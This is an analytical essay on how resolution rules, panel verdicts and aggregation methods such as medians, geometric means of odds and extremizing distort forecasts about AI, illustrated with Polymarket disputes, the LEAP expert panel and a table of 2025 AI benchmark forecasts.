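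The filing left no doubt that Strategy had sold Bitcoin in May, so P(event) was 1 and the price of "yes" afterwards measured only P(yes given event), the probability that the market would resolve to "yes" given the sale. That price was about 12 cents, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). Anyone who read it as the probability of a sale would have been wrong by 88 percentage points, even though the traders were right about the ruling.

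Polymarket had run the same question with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December, and both resolved yes, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. Someone who saw only the three rulings would infer that Strategy first sold in June. The same problem can affect research. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rules, because settlement comes later. This is a sensible way to handle slow settlement, but it can't recover the date of a quiet action that a company announced the following week. Questions about what AI companies' unreleased models can do can have the same problem, since a company may reach a milestone before the deadline and announce it only afterwards.

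The opposite error is to resolve a question as "yes" when the event has not happened. Polymarket ran a $16 million market on whether the Trump administration would declassify files about UFOs in 2025. It settled as "yes" even though the government had released no documents, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a "YES" UFO vote*. Late buyers had paid between 99 and 99.9 cents. Anyone reading that price would surely have expected to see some files, although declassifying a file and releasing it are arguably separate acts.

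Voters may also have money on the outcome. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that UMA holders who ruled on disputes had often placed bets in the same markets. According to Coinlive's summary of a Bloomberg analysis, nine large wallets held nearly half the voting power among more than 6,400 addresses that had voted over three years. If a few holders can settle a market in their own favour, P(yes given no event) depends on who owns tokens as well as on how clear the rules are.

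### Markets on AI

Forecasts about AI can mislead even without a formal dispute. One Polymarket question asked whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. That summer Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). But the market's rules named two sources for the answer, the websites of the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, which are both prize projects with their own entry conditions. In late trades listed by Struct, a website that displays Polymarket data, "no" cost 99.9 cents. Anyone who charted that price as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have seen confidence fall to almost zero in the year AI reached the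 gold-medal standard.

In another market, traders bet on whether Anthropic would release a "Claude Mythos" model by 9 June 2026. The rules, as shown on Orrery, another site that displays these markets, were broader than the title and also accepted any model that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class". Anthropic released one on 9 June under the name Claude Fable 5, according to the text of a later market on Orrery, and Struct shows "yes" at 100%. The ruling probably matched what most traders cared about.

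Rule-writers also make simple mistakes. The rules for a market on the release of xAI's model Grok 4 require Anthropic to announce it, presumably because somebody copied the sentence from a question about Claude. On a literal reading, the answer would have been no even if xAI had released Grok 4 to the public. The same rules name xAI as the main source of evidence, so a sensible resolver would ignore the mistake, but traders had to guess whether the resolver would do so.

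Questions about which company has the "best" AI model mostly rely on one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. An option called style control adjusts the scores for the length and formatting of answers. Accrue's contracts *Which company has best AI model end of August?* and *Which company has top AI model end of December?* are nearly identical apart from their style control setting. Kalshi and Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* uses a rank that allows for statistical uncertainty, so models with similar scores can share first place.

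| Contract | What decides | What happens in a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Accrue, August 2025 | Score, style control off | First company in alphabetical order wins |
| Accrue, December 2025 | Score, style control on | First company in alphabetical order wins |
| Kalshi | Rank allowing for uncertainty | Higher score wins, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Robinhood, end of 2025 | Rank allowing for uncertainty, style control off | Every company resolves no |

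The last line matters most. Suppose Google has a 50% chance of having the highest score, and there is a 40% chance, whoever leads, that two models share first rank. Google then has a 50% chance of a yes under Kalshi's tie-break and a 30% chance under Robinhood's. Under Robinhood's rule, the probabilities for all companies add up to 60%, because nobody wins in the other 40% of cases. A commentator who saw the two prices might conclude that Robinhood's traders had less faith in Google than Kalshi's did, when both groups could agree completely about the leaderboard.

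### How often questions go wrong

Disputes are rare. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, collected every Polymarket event they could retrieve up to 27 October 2025 and found that users had disputed 558 of 140,582, or about 0.4%. The total includes events that were still open, so the rate among settled ones must be somewhat higher. The disputed events had a trading volume of $972 million. According to Coinlive's summary of the Bloomberg analysis, about 230 contracts were disputed in April 2026, under 1% of all contracts, and disputes become more frequent as markets get larger. The questions that newspapers quote are therefore more likely than average to be disputed.

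A dispute does not necessarily mean the ruling was wrong. Wen and colleagues gave five AI models the 259 disputed markets that had reached a final result and let them search only for information from before the UMA decision. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the token holders most often, on 232 markets (90%). In the other 27, either the model or the token holders could have been wrong. Even if all 27 rulings were wrong, they would be a tiny share of all Polymarket's results.

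Nobody knows how many undisputed rulings are wrong, but one study has checked a small sample of rulings made by AI. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions and later resolve them, and paid an expert forecaster to resolve a random 100 by hand. The agents had got four wrong. One yes should have been a no, one no should have been a yes, and two questions should have been annulled. One false yes in 100 questions is far too little evidence to estimate a rate, but it is close to the 1% that made up half the forecast for a 1-in-100 event.

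Wen and colleagues tested whether four AI models could tell from the rules alone which markets would end in dispute. The best, a 2025 model, was right 57% of the time on a set where guessing gives 50%. They conclude that disputes come mainly from developments in the world, such as conflicting reports and late confirmation. That goes a little too far, because the models may have missed flaws in the rules. In one of their examples, a market with more than $200 million in volume, traders bet on whether President Zelenskyy of Ukraine would wear a suit before July 2025. He came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some traders considered a suit, but the token holders ruled that it wasn't. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a requirement of "permanent" peace.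 Each dispute needed both an imprecise word and an event that was hard to classify under it, and question-writers can control only the wording.

Annulment is more common than dispute. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8% and estimate a rate of about 4% for their own machine-written questions, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 8%. Their human checker annulled three questions, all because data was missing. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

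If Metaculus annuls a question, nobody gains or loses, so a forecaster should report the chance of yes among the cases that do resolve. This changes the number whenever one outcome is likelier to cause trouble than the other. Suppose an AI milestone has a 30% chance. If it happens, there is a 20% chance that people will disagree about whether it meets the criteria and the staff will annul the question. If it doesn't, the chance of annulment is only 3%. Overall about 8% of such questions end in annulment, which is the Metaculus average, and the best forecast is

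0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.97) ≈ 26%

The gap of four missing points is modest. For a milestone as contested as artificial general intelligence, the chance that the question is annulled after the event could be much higher, which would widen the gap.

### Asking what a panel will say

When an outcome is too broad for any test or news report to settle, an organiser can let a group of people decide, which is known as intersubjective resolution. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the first round of LEAP, its expert panel, in the summer of 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

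Participants predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute's report and its announcement presented these as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but participants did not say how likely each scenario was.

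The blogger titotal explained why the two can differ, with an example that follows the formula at the start of this section. Imagine someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it comes, this person expects a 90% chance that the panel will collectively choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, a 20% chance that the panel will choose it anyway. The chance of that verdict is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

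More than two fifths of the total comes from the panel being wrong. Panel errors raise the figure even without a bias towards "rapid". With a 10% chance of error in each direction, it is still 28%.

LEAP's question was a further step away, since it asked for a share of votes. Suppose the chance of rapid progress is still 23%, and that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will if it isn't. The best single answer depends on how the institute scores it. Under squared error, which the institute uses, it is the average share, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. (In titotal's post, which counts votes on a panel of 57, rounding turns this into 35%.) Under absolute error, which penalizes a ten-point miss twice as much as a five-point miss, it is the median share, which is 20% because slower progress is more likely. The chance that "rapid" gets the most votes is 23%, because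 it wins only if progress is rapid. The same beliefs therefore give 23%, 36% or 20%, and all three are correct answers to questions that few people would distinguish on a first reading.

Yarrow Bouchard's post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) raised the same problem earlier. Bouchard points out that a forecaster who thinks 30% of panelists will choose "slow" will answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it. Bouchard also imagines asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The share will be close to zero or close to 100%, so it is hard to see how the answers could reveal a probability.

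If forecasts of the panel's vote share are scored by squared error, someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption, and expects the volcanologists to be unanimous and right, minimises the expected penalty by answering 51%. So the predicted vote share equals the probability when the panel will agree on the truth and forecasters know how to minimise their expected penalty. Volcanologists would probably agree about an eruption, but some three hundred people seem much less likely to agree on whether AI progress was "moderate" or "rapid".

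When panelists can disagree, the best answers move away from the extremes. If 90% of them would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% would choose it in a slower world, the best answer is 20% plus 0.7 times the probability of rapid progress. Even someone who thinks rapid progress impossible should then say 20%, and the experts' 23% could reflect a belief that rapid progress has a 4% chance. That belief would be 16% if only 10% of panelists would choose "rapid" in a slower world, and 23% if the panel would be perfect. We can't tell from the answers which of these applies, or whether respondents did any such arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, later said that he had misread it. If many others also just gave the chance of each scenario, the original report was accidentally closer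 to the truth than the question's wording suggests.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended the design to titotal. He argued that a stubborn panelist may call progress rapid whatever happens, and that it is useful to ask such a person to predict the other panelists' answers because researchers can reward accurate predictions. titotal replied that one number can't separate a forecaster's beliefs about progress from their beliefs about the panel. A forecaster who answers 50% may trust the panel and think rapid progress as likely as not, or may expect the panelists to choose at random. titotal suggested first asking for the probability of each scenario, then asking for the panel's likely verdict as a separate question that the institute can score. That seems right, and it would take each respondent a minute or two. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings,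 which rest on many other questions, and titotal accepted this.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed both texts to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

### Where the slowest scenario starts

Bouchard first criticized the scenarios. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints and produce a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as one from a major label. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Bouchard considered this close to general intelligence and objected that people who expected AI to stall had no way to say so. Calling so much progress "slow" might also lead respondents to think of it as the least that could happen.

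One of the report's authors replied that respondents had to choose the *best* match, so "slow" also covers worlds with less progress than it describes, and "rapid" covers worlds with more. The question was meant to cover the middle of the range, while other LEAP questions, such as the one using the Technological Richter Scale, covered the extremes. Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. The author agreed that the published results had to mention the "best match" condition, and said that some people held the opposite view from Bouchard's, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

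The defence addresses the logic of the answer categories but not how they influence answers. Partition dependence alone would pull answers towards a third for each scenario, and a different lowest scenario could change what people regard as normal. Bouchard is right that only a second version of the question, given to a random part of the panel, would show how much this mattered. The worry that even the lowest scenario was too high to reach now looks weaker. The slow scenario has AI rarely solving difficult problems in a new way, but in the autumn of 2026 AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. The worry is more plausible for the scenario's household robots. If AI is superb at mathematics but robots are clumsy, none of the three descriptions fits, and each panelist in 2030 will have to decide which part counts for more.

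### A majority vote on general AI

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, with the panel again deciding the outcome. The first part asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. The second asked what year this would happen, if it did. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

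The median expert gave 80% to the first part. For the year, the median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80% and a median year of 2047.

Headlines that say experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050 omit the condition that AGI happens at all. Experts give that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% times 50%, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and the chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than the headlines say. These figures treat the medians as one person's beliefs, which is only roughly right.

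The panel's verdict could also come well before or after the event. The definition requires success in "every" occupation, so a strict panelist could vote no for years because of a single exception, such as a kind of negotiation at which people still do better. Others may vote yes early, based on a general impression. Even the institute's own article is inconsistent about the definition. A footnote describes AGI as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard for each task but doesn't require success in every occupation. And if opinion stays near 50% for a decade, a few changed votes could move the official date by years, because the threshold is a bare majority.

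Panelists who forecast the vote will also vote in it, much as UMA holders can rule on their own bets, though one vote among hundreds gives a panelist little power. A more basic problem is that LEAP's monthly rounds are due to end in 2028, so there will be no vote in 2050 to predict unless the institute keeps reconvening the panel or its successors. Respondents then have to imagine who would be on such a panel and what its members would think of AI by that time. The 20% chance of no majority before 2100 may partly reflect respondents who expect the technology but not the vote.

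## What averaging removes and what it leaves in

On many questions, a panel of hundreds is more trustworthy than any one of its members, because averaging cancels much of the error that people make independently. But an error they all share stays in the average, however many people are on the panel.

### Shared errors

Let t be the right probability, and suppose that forecaster i reports

xᵢ = t + b + eᵢ

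where b is an error that everybody makes, for instance because one wording misleads them all, and eᵢ is that person's own error. The personal errors are independent, average zero and have variance s². When somebody adds up n forecasts and divides by n, b goes in n times and comes out whole. The personal errors point in different directions, so they partly cancel, and the variance of their average is only s²/n. The expected squared error of the mean is therefore

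b² + s²/n

The table takes the square root of this to give a typical error in percentage points. It assumes that personal errors are typically 15 points and that the wording, if it misleads, adds 10 points to everyone's answer.

| Forecasters | Typical error, harmless wording | Typical error, misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 10.0 |

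Surveying a thousand people instead of ten removes nine tenths of the error if the wording is harmless, but only about one point of an eleven-point error if the wording is misleading. The larger survey may even do more harm, because its 95% confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in who answered, and would extend less than a point either side of a figure that is ten points off.

Errors can also be partly shared, for example when many forecasters have read the same article. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρs². With a correlation of 0.2, a crowd of any size is no better than five independent forecasters. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* explains that independent judgements in a large crowd fall on both sides of the truth, but heavily correlated ones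 mostly fall on the same side, so averaging cancels little of their error. AI forecasters have the same problem. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best combinations on 113 Metaculus questions used accurate models that made different mistakes.

Betting on American football is a clear example of a crowd sharing an error. Bookmakers set a point spread, the margin by which the favourite must win for a bet on it to pay off. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had fans wager more than $20,000 over a season against spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage. The crowd picked favourites more often than underdogs, even when bettors knew about the disadvantage, and the bias grew as the season went on. One of the researchers explains on the blog Data Colada that people first ask themselves who will win, which is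 easier than judging the spread, and rarely change their answer afterwards. Forecasters make a similar mistake when they answer a question's title instead of its resolution criteria.

When Simmons and colleagues instead asked fans to estimate the difference in points, the crowd's predictions were unbiased. Organisers who don't know which wording is best can randomly assign different wordings to panel members. If the wordings bias answers in different directions, some of the bias cancels, as personal errors do. If the answers differ a lot between wordings, everyone can at least see that there is a problem.

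### How many forecasters are enough

On Metaculus, adding forecasters improved accuracy less as the crowd grew. On 163 yes-or-no questions that each drew between 32 and 90 people, the crowd's average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. By the formula above, the improvement from eight to 32 should be a quarter of the improvement from two to eight, but it was nearly half, perhaps because news arrived while the crowds were growing.

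Comparisons across different questions are noisier. Across 626 questions with deadlines under a year, the score was 0.196 for those with two to seven forecasters, 0.170 for those with 32 to 45, and 0.133 for those with 91 to 127. But questions that attract more forecasters may be easier, and the overall trend was barely compatible with no effect. All three scores are well above zero. Part of the remaining score is the unavoidable penalty for uncertain events, and part may be error that forecasters share, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

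### Combining 0.1%, 1% and 30%

When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds typically differ by less than three points. For rare events the choice matters far more. Suppose three people put the chance of an AI disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 30%, and then one of them changes their mind:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 10.4% | 1% | 1.6% |
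| 0.001%, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 30.4% | 1% | 4.3% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest forecast and barely changes whether the lowest is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both the highest and lowest forecasts, while the median is sensitive to neither.

Averaging the same forecasts of human extinction from AI in different ways can change the headline risk by a factor of 22. Of 163 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, seven gave a probability of exactly zero by 2100, and a single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero for the whole group. With those seven excluded and each remaining forecast converted to a yearly risk, the mean was 0.12%, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean of odds 0.0055%.

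The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean. If one of several experts has the right model and nobody knows which, the mean of their probabilities is the right answer. One unreliable member of a group of 100 can move the mean by at most one percentage point, but can move the average log odds (equivalent to the geometric mean of odds) without limit. Probabilities are also the natural scale for decisions because expected losses are proportional to them. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster should care a great deal about the possibility that a forecaster who said 30% is right.

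A reply to the essay imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a very good bet, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. Another commenter responds with a question about the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people judge by the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus and says one in ten. Here the tenth person is the only one worth listening to. Because the estimates are the same in both cases, no formula that uses only the numbers can get both right.

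The geometric mean of odds does well when extreme forecasts come from better-informed people. In another commenter's simulation, experts watch the same process but stop at different random times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so a method that gives extreme forecasts more weight performs best. Forecasting AI extinction probably doesn't resemble this. An extreme figure there may come from better information, but it may also come from the answer format or a habit of typing many zeros.

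The geometric mean of odds has done slightly better than the mean and the median in tests on real questions. Ville Satopää and colleagues found that it beat both in a 2014 study of 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, with more weight on recent forecasts, it scored 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean (lower is better). Without the extra weight, all three scored between 0.130 and 0.138, so giving old forecasts less weight mattered more than the choice of formula.

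A few careless or mischievous answers can't move the median much. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, pooled the first thirty forecasts on questions from the tournament that produced the superforecasters, and found that the median generally beat the mean. Keeping only the forecasters with the best past accuracy brought some of the clearest further gains. The median is a good summary of what a typical forecaster thinks, but it has a weakness as an estimate of risk, because almost half the panel could go from 1% to 60% without changing it.

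### Pushing the aggregate towards 0 or 1

Some organisers pool the forecasts and then *extremize* the result, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1. They usually do this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it should be 3/4 because together they have seen two heads. Averaging gives 2/3 in both cases. The average is therefore not extreme enough when people hold different evidence, which extremizing is meant to correct.

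*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites Hora (2004) and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), who showed that the plain mean of probabilities is, on average, not extreme enough. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for a related pooling method, a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than to hurt whenever forecasters differ in how much they know, though it also shows that a push can hurt. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) justifies a push in a similar way for forecasts of quantities.

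Extremizing has a mixed record in practice. Extremized odds had the best Brier score in Satopää's comparison. On the 847 Metaculus questions, raising the odds to the power 2.5 improved the Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.115, and it worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, from 0.370 to 0.386. On its AI questions, Metaculus tested an aggregate that gives more weight to people with good records and then extremizes. It did better than the median on yes-or-no questions (0.182 against 0.207) but slightly worse on questions about dates and quantities (0.103 against 0.096), where the crowd was sometimes already overconfident and extremizing made that worse. Because Metaculus tested the weighting and extremizing together, the improvement on yes-or-no questions may come entirely from the weighting.

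### Do these results carry over to rare events?

Extremizing can move a forecast in the wrong direction when an event is rare. It pushes the forecast towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer, while new evidence moves people away from their starting point, which can be the opposite direction. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 10%, find independent evidence and both end at 25%. Each expert's evidence triples the odds, so together the evidence multiplies the odds by nine, and the right answer is 50%. Ordinary extremizing would give a forecast below 25%.

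The gap is much larger with smaller probabilities. Suppose two experts start from a 0.1% chance of some AI disaster, and each then sees independent evidence that raises their estimate to 3%. Combining the evidence gives about 49%, while raising the pooled odds to the power 2.5 lowers the forecast to 0.017%. Real experts on AI risk share most of their evidence, so 49% would be far too high for them, but the example shows that even the direction of the right adjustment depends on where the forecasters started.

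*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) discusses proofs that, in the worst case, pooling forecasts beats picking one forecaster at random by only a constant factor. It then shows that asking the experts extra questions can improve the result drastically. An obvious question to add is what starting point each expert used.

A second difficulty is that personal errors stop cancelling near zero. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance can err in either direction, but someone who thinks it has a 0.1% chance has almost no room to err downwards. In the noise model from an earlier section, where people misread 5% of the cases they recall, a 0.1% event gets an average estimate of 5.1%, and adding more forecasters does not correct it. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* uses a model of how the brain sorts evidence and similarly predicts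 that crowds are accurate about typical values and systematically wrong about extreme ones. Rounding, which *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds* treats as a separate source of crowd error, may add to the problem. Around 50%, people who round up offset those who round down, but people who think the chance is 0.3% and are unwilling to write zero all round up to 1%.

The usual tests also can't reveal much about rare events. If the true chance is 0.1%, forecasting 1% adds an expected 0.00008 to the Brier score, whereas the mean and the geometric mean of odds differed by 0.006 on Metaculus. About 300 independent questions, all resolving no, would be needed to cast serious doubt on a method that gives 1% each time. The evidence for preferring one formula comes from questions on which the formulas nearly agree, so it is weak support for any of them on extinction, where they differ by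 a factor of 22. Publishing several aggregates, or the whole distribution of answers, is safer.

### Aggregates that break the rules of probability

Every member of a group can be consistent while the aggregate is not. Suppose a question offers three periods in which an AI milestone might arrive, the last of them including "never":

| | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2039 | 2040 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
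| First forecaster | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Third forecaster | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Each person's answers add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 90%. Medians can also total more than 100%. If each forecaster gave 10% to a different period and 45% to each of the other two, the medians would total 135%. The geometric mean of odds has the same fault in a milder form. When three people each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the others, it comes to about 32.5% for each outcome, or about 97% in all. Arithmetic means always total 100% if each person's answers do.

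The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all preserve the extension rule. If everyone gives the broader event at least as high a probability as the narrower one, the aggregate for the broader event will also be at least as high. So if the same people's forecasts are pooled in the same way for both events and the narrower event comes out higher, at least one of those people must have been inconsistent.

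Means fail when somebody multiplies them. Take a chain of two steps. One forecaster puts both steps at 90% and the other puts both at 10%, each second step being conditional on the first. Their probabilities for the whole chain are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. But the mean for each step is 50%, and 50% × 50% is only 25%. In general,

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

where the covariance is positive if people who rate one step high also rate the other high. Here it is 16 points. If instead one forecaster had said 90% then 10%, and the other 10% then 90%, the mean for the chain would have been 9%, below the product.

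The error comes from weighting both people's answers equally on the second step, even though the person who is pessimistic about step one thinks step two will hardly ever come up. If each person's answer for step two is weighted by their probability for step one, the average for step two is 82%, and 50% × 82% gives 41% again.

Disagreement of this kind could explain why Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 1% to Carlsmith's whole argument when their answers to his six premises multiply to 0.2%. Suppose, using invented figures, that one superforecaster in ten put the last three premises at 70%, 41% and 76%, and the rest put them at 20%, 1% and 36%. The means would be the published 25%, 5% and 40%. If everyone gave the published figures for the first three premises and multiplied correctly, the mean for the whole argument would be 0.94%, close to the 1% they gave. This explanation requires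 the published aggregates to behave like means. With medians, the same group would show 0.03% whether one multiplied the median answers to the premises or took the median forecast for the whole argument.

The options for avoiding all these problems with a better formula are limited. Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that when there are three or more possible outcomes, only weighted means, which statisticians call *linear pooling*, meet three conditions. The group's probabilities must add up correctly, its probability for an event must depend only on what its members said about that event, and it must match their view when they are unanimous.

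Linear pooling has its own defect, which is that the result depends on whether forecasts are averaged before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose two forecasters say 10% and 50%, and then evidence arrives that is nine times as likely if the event is going to happen. If the organiser averages first and then updates, 30% becomes 79%. If the forecasters update first, they reach 50% and 90%, and the mean is 70%. The geometric mean of odds gives 75% in either order. In *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, Genest, McConway and Schervish worked out every formula for which the order makes no difference, and the conditions under which the formula has to be *geometric pooling*, which multiplies people's probabilities for each outcome, takes the appropriate root and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

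The rescaling makes geometric pooling fail McConway's second requirement. In the three-outcome example, it gives the first outcome 32.5% if the organiser asks only whether that outcome will happen, and 33.3% if the organiser asks about all three. No method has both properties except adopting all of one person's forecasts. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth, and that the choice among the alternatives depends on whether people's information is shared or private. The conflict hardly matters for a single published number on a single question, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to multiply, add or update aggregates.

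### One question, two readings

Suppose a survey asks whether AI will cause "a disaster" by 2035. Half the forecasters take this to mean a million deaths and say about 5%. The other half take it to mean a billion dollars of damage and say about 45%. The mean is 25%, which matches neither group's forecast. The geometric mean of odds gives 17%, and the median could fall anywhere between 5% and 45%. Adding more forecasters would only make the 25% estimate more precise.

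The aggregate can also rise as if people were growing more alarmed about AI, even when nobody has changed their mind. If a widely reported computer failure makes people think of financial damage, and the share who read the question broadly grows from 50% to 70%, the mean rises from 25% to 33%. The median would jump from the narrow readers' forecasts to the broad readers' forecasts as soon as the broad readers became a majority.

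The spread of the answers is the first clue to whether forecasters understood the question in the same way. On a large set of Metaculus questions, the middle half of the forecasts spanned about 20 points on average, and the span hardly changed as the number of forecasters rose from two to 32. In the disaster example, it would be about 40 points, with two clusters and few answers in between. But two clusters can also form when people understand the question in the same way and disagree about AI. The two clusters in AI researchers' forecasts of full automation of labor could have either cause.

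Forecasters' written reasons can help separate differences in how they read the question from other disagreements. A coder who can't see the probabilities sorts the explanations by what each person counts as a disaster, and an analyst then compares the forecasts within each group. If answers in each group typically vary by 10 points around the group's average, the difference in reading accounts for 80% of the total variance. If the groups have similar averages, the disagreement is about something else.

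Language models make this affordable. Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o check 55,463 explanations for sixty patterns of reasoning for about $400, less than a cent per explanation. One pattern, close attention to the resolution criteria, would show which forecasters had read the rules but not how they had interpreted them, so an analyst would have to write a new pattern for each suspected ambiguity. The scores also need checking by hand, because GPT-4o gave the same score only 60% of the time when it looked for one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together. Half of the explanations had 35 words or fewer, which often leaves no room to say how the forecaster interpreted the question.

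Asking every forecaster about a borderline case before they forecast would be more reliable: "If an AI error wiped out $2 billion in share values and nobody died, would that count?" The organiser could then publish a separate aggregate for each reading. This would also reveal ambiguity that doesn't show up in the spread of forecasts. Forecasters who notice that a question is vague should average over the ways it might resolve. Suppose they all think the resolver is equally likely to choose either of two readings, and agree that the probability is 5% under one and 45% under the other. They will all answer 25%. This narrow spread looks like a firm consensus about AI, although the 25% depends partly on a guess about which reading the resolver will choose.

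## How AI forecasts of different breadth and size turned out

Forecasters can discover the errors they share only by comparing their forecasts with what happened. Enough AI questions have now resolved to check whether forecasters do worse on AI's effects on the world than on its test scores, and worse still on very large advances. The record is short, and the errors have no simple relationship to breadth or size.

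### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people what AI would achieve by the end of the year. The survey drew 421 forecasters, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers. Most came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. They were unusual in expecting a great deal from AI. Half thought high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

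| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
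| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
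| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% chance | Lapsed |

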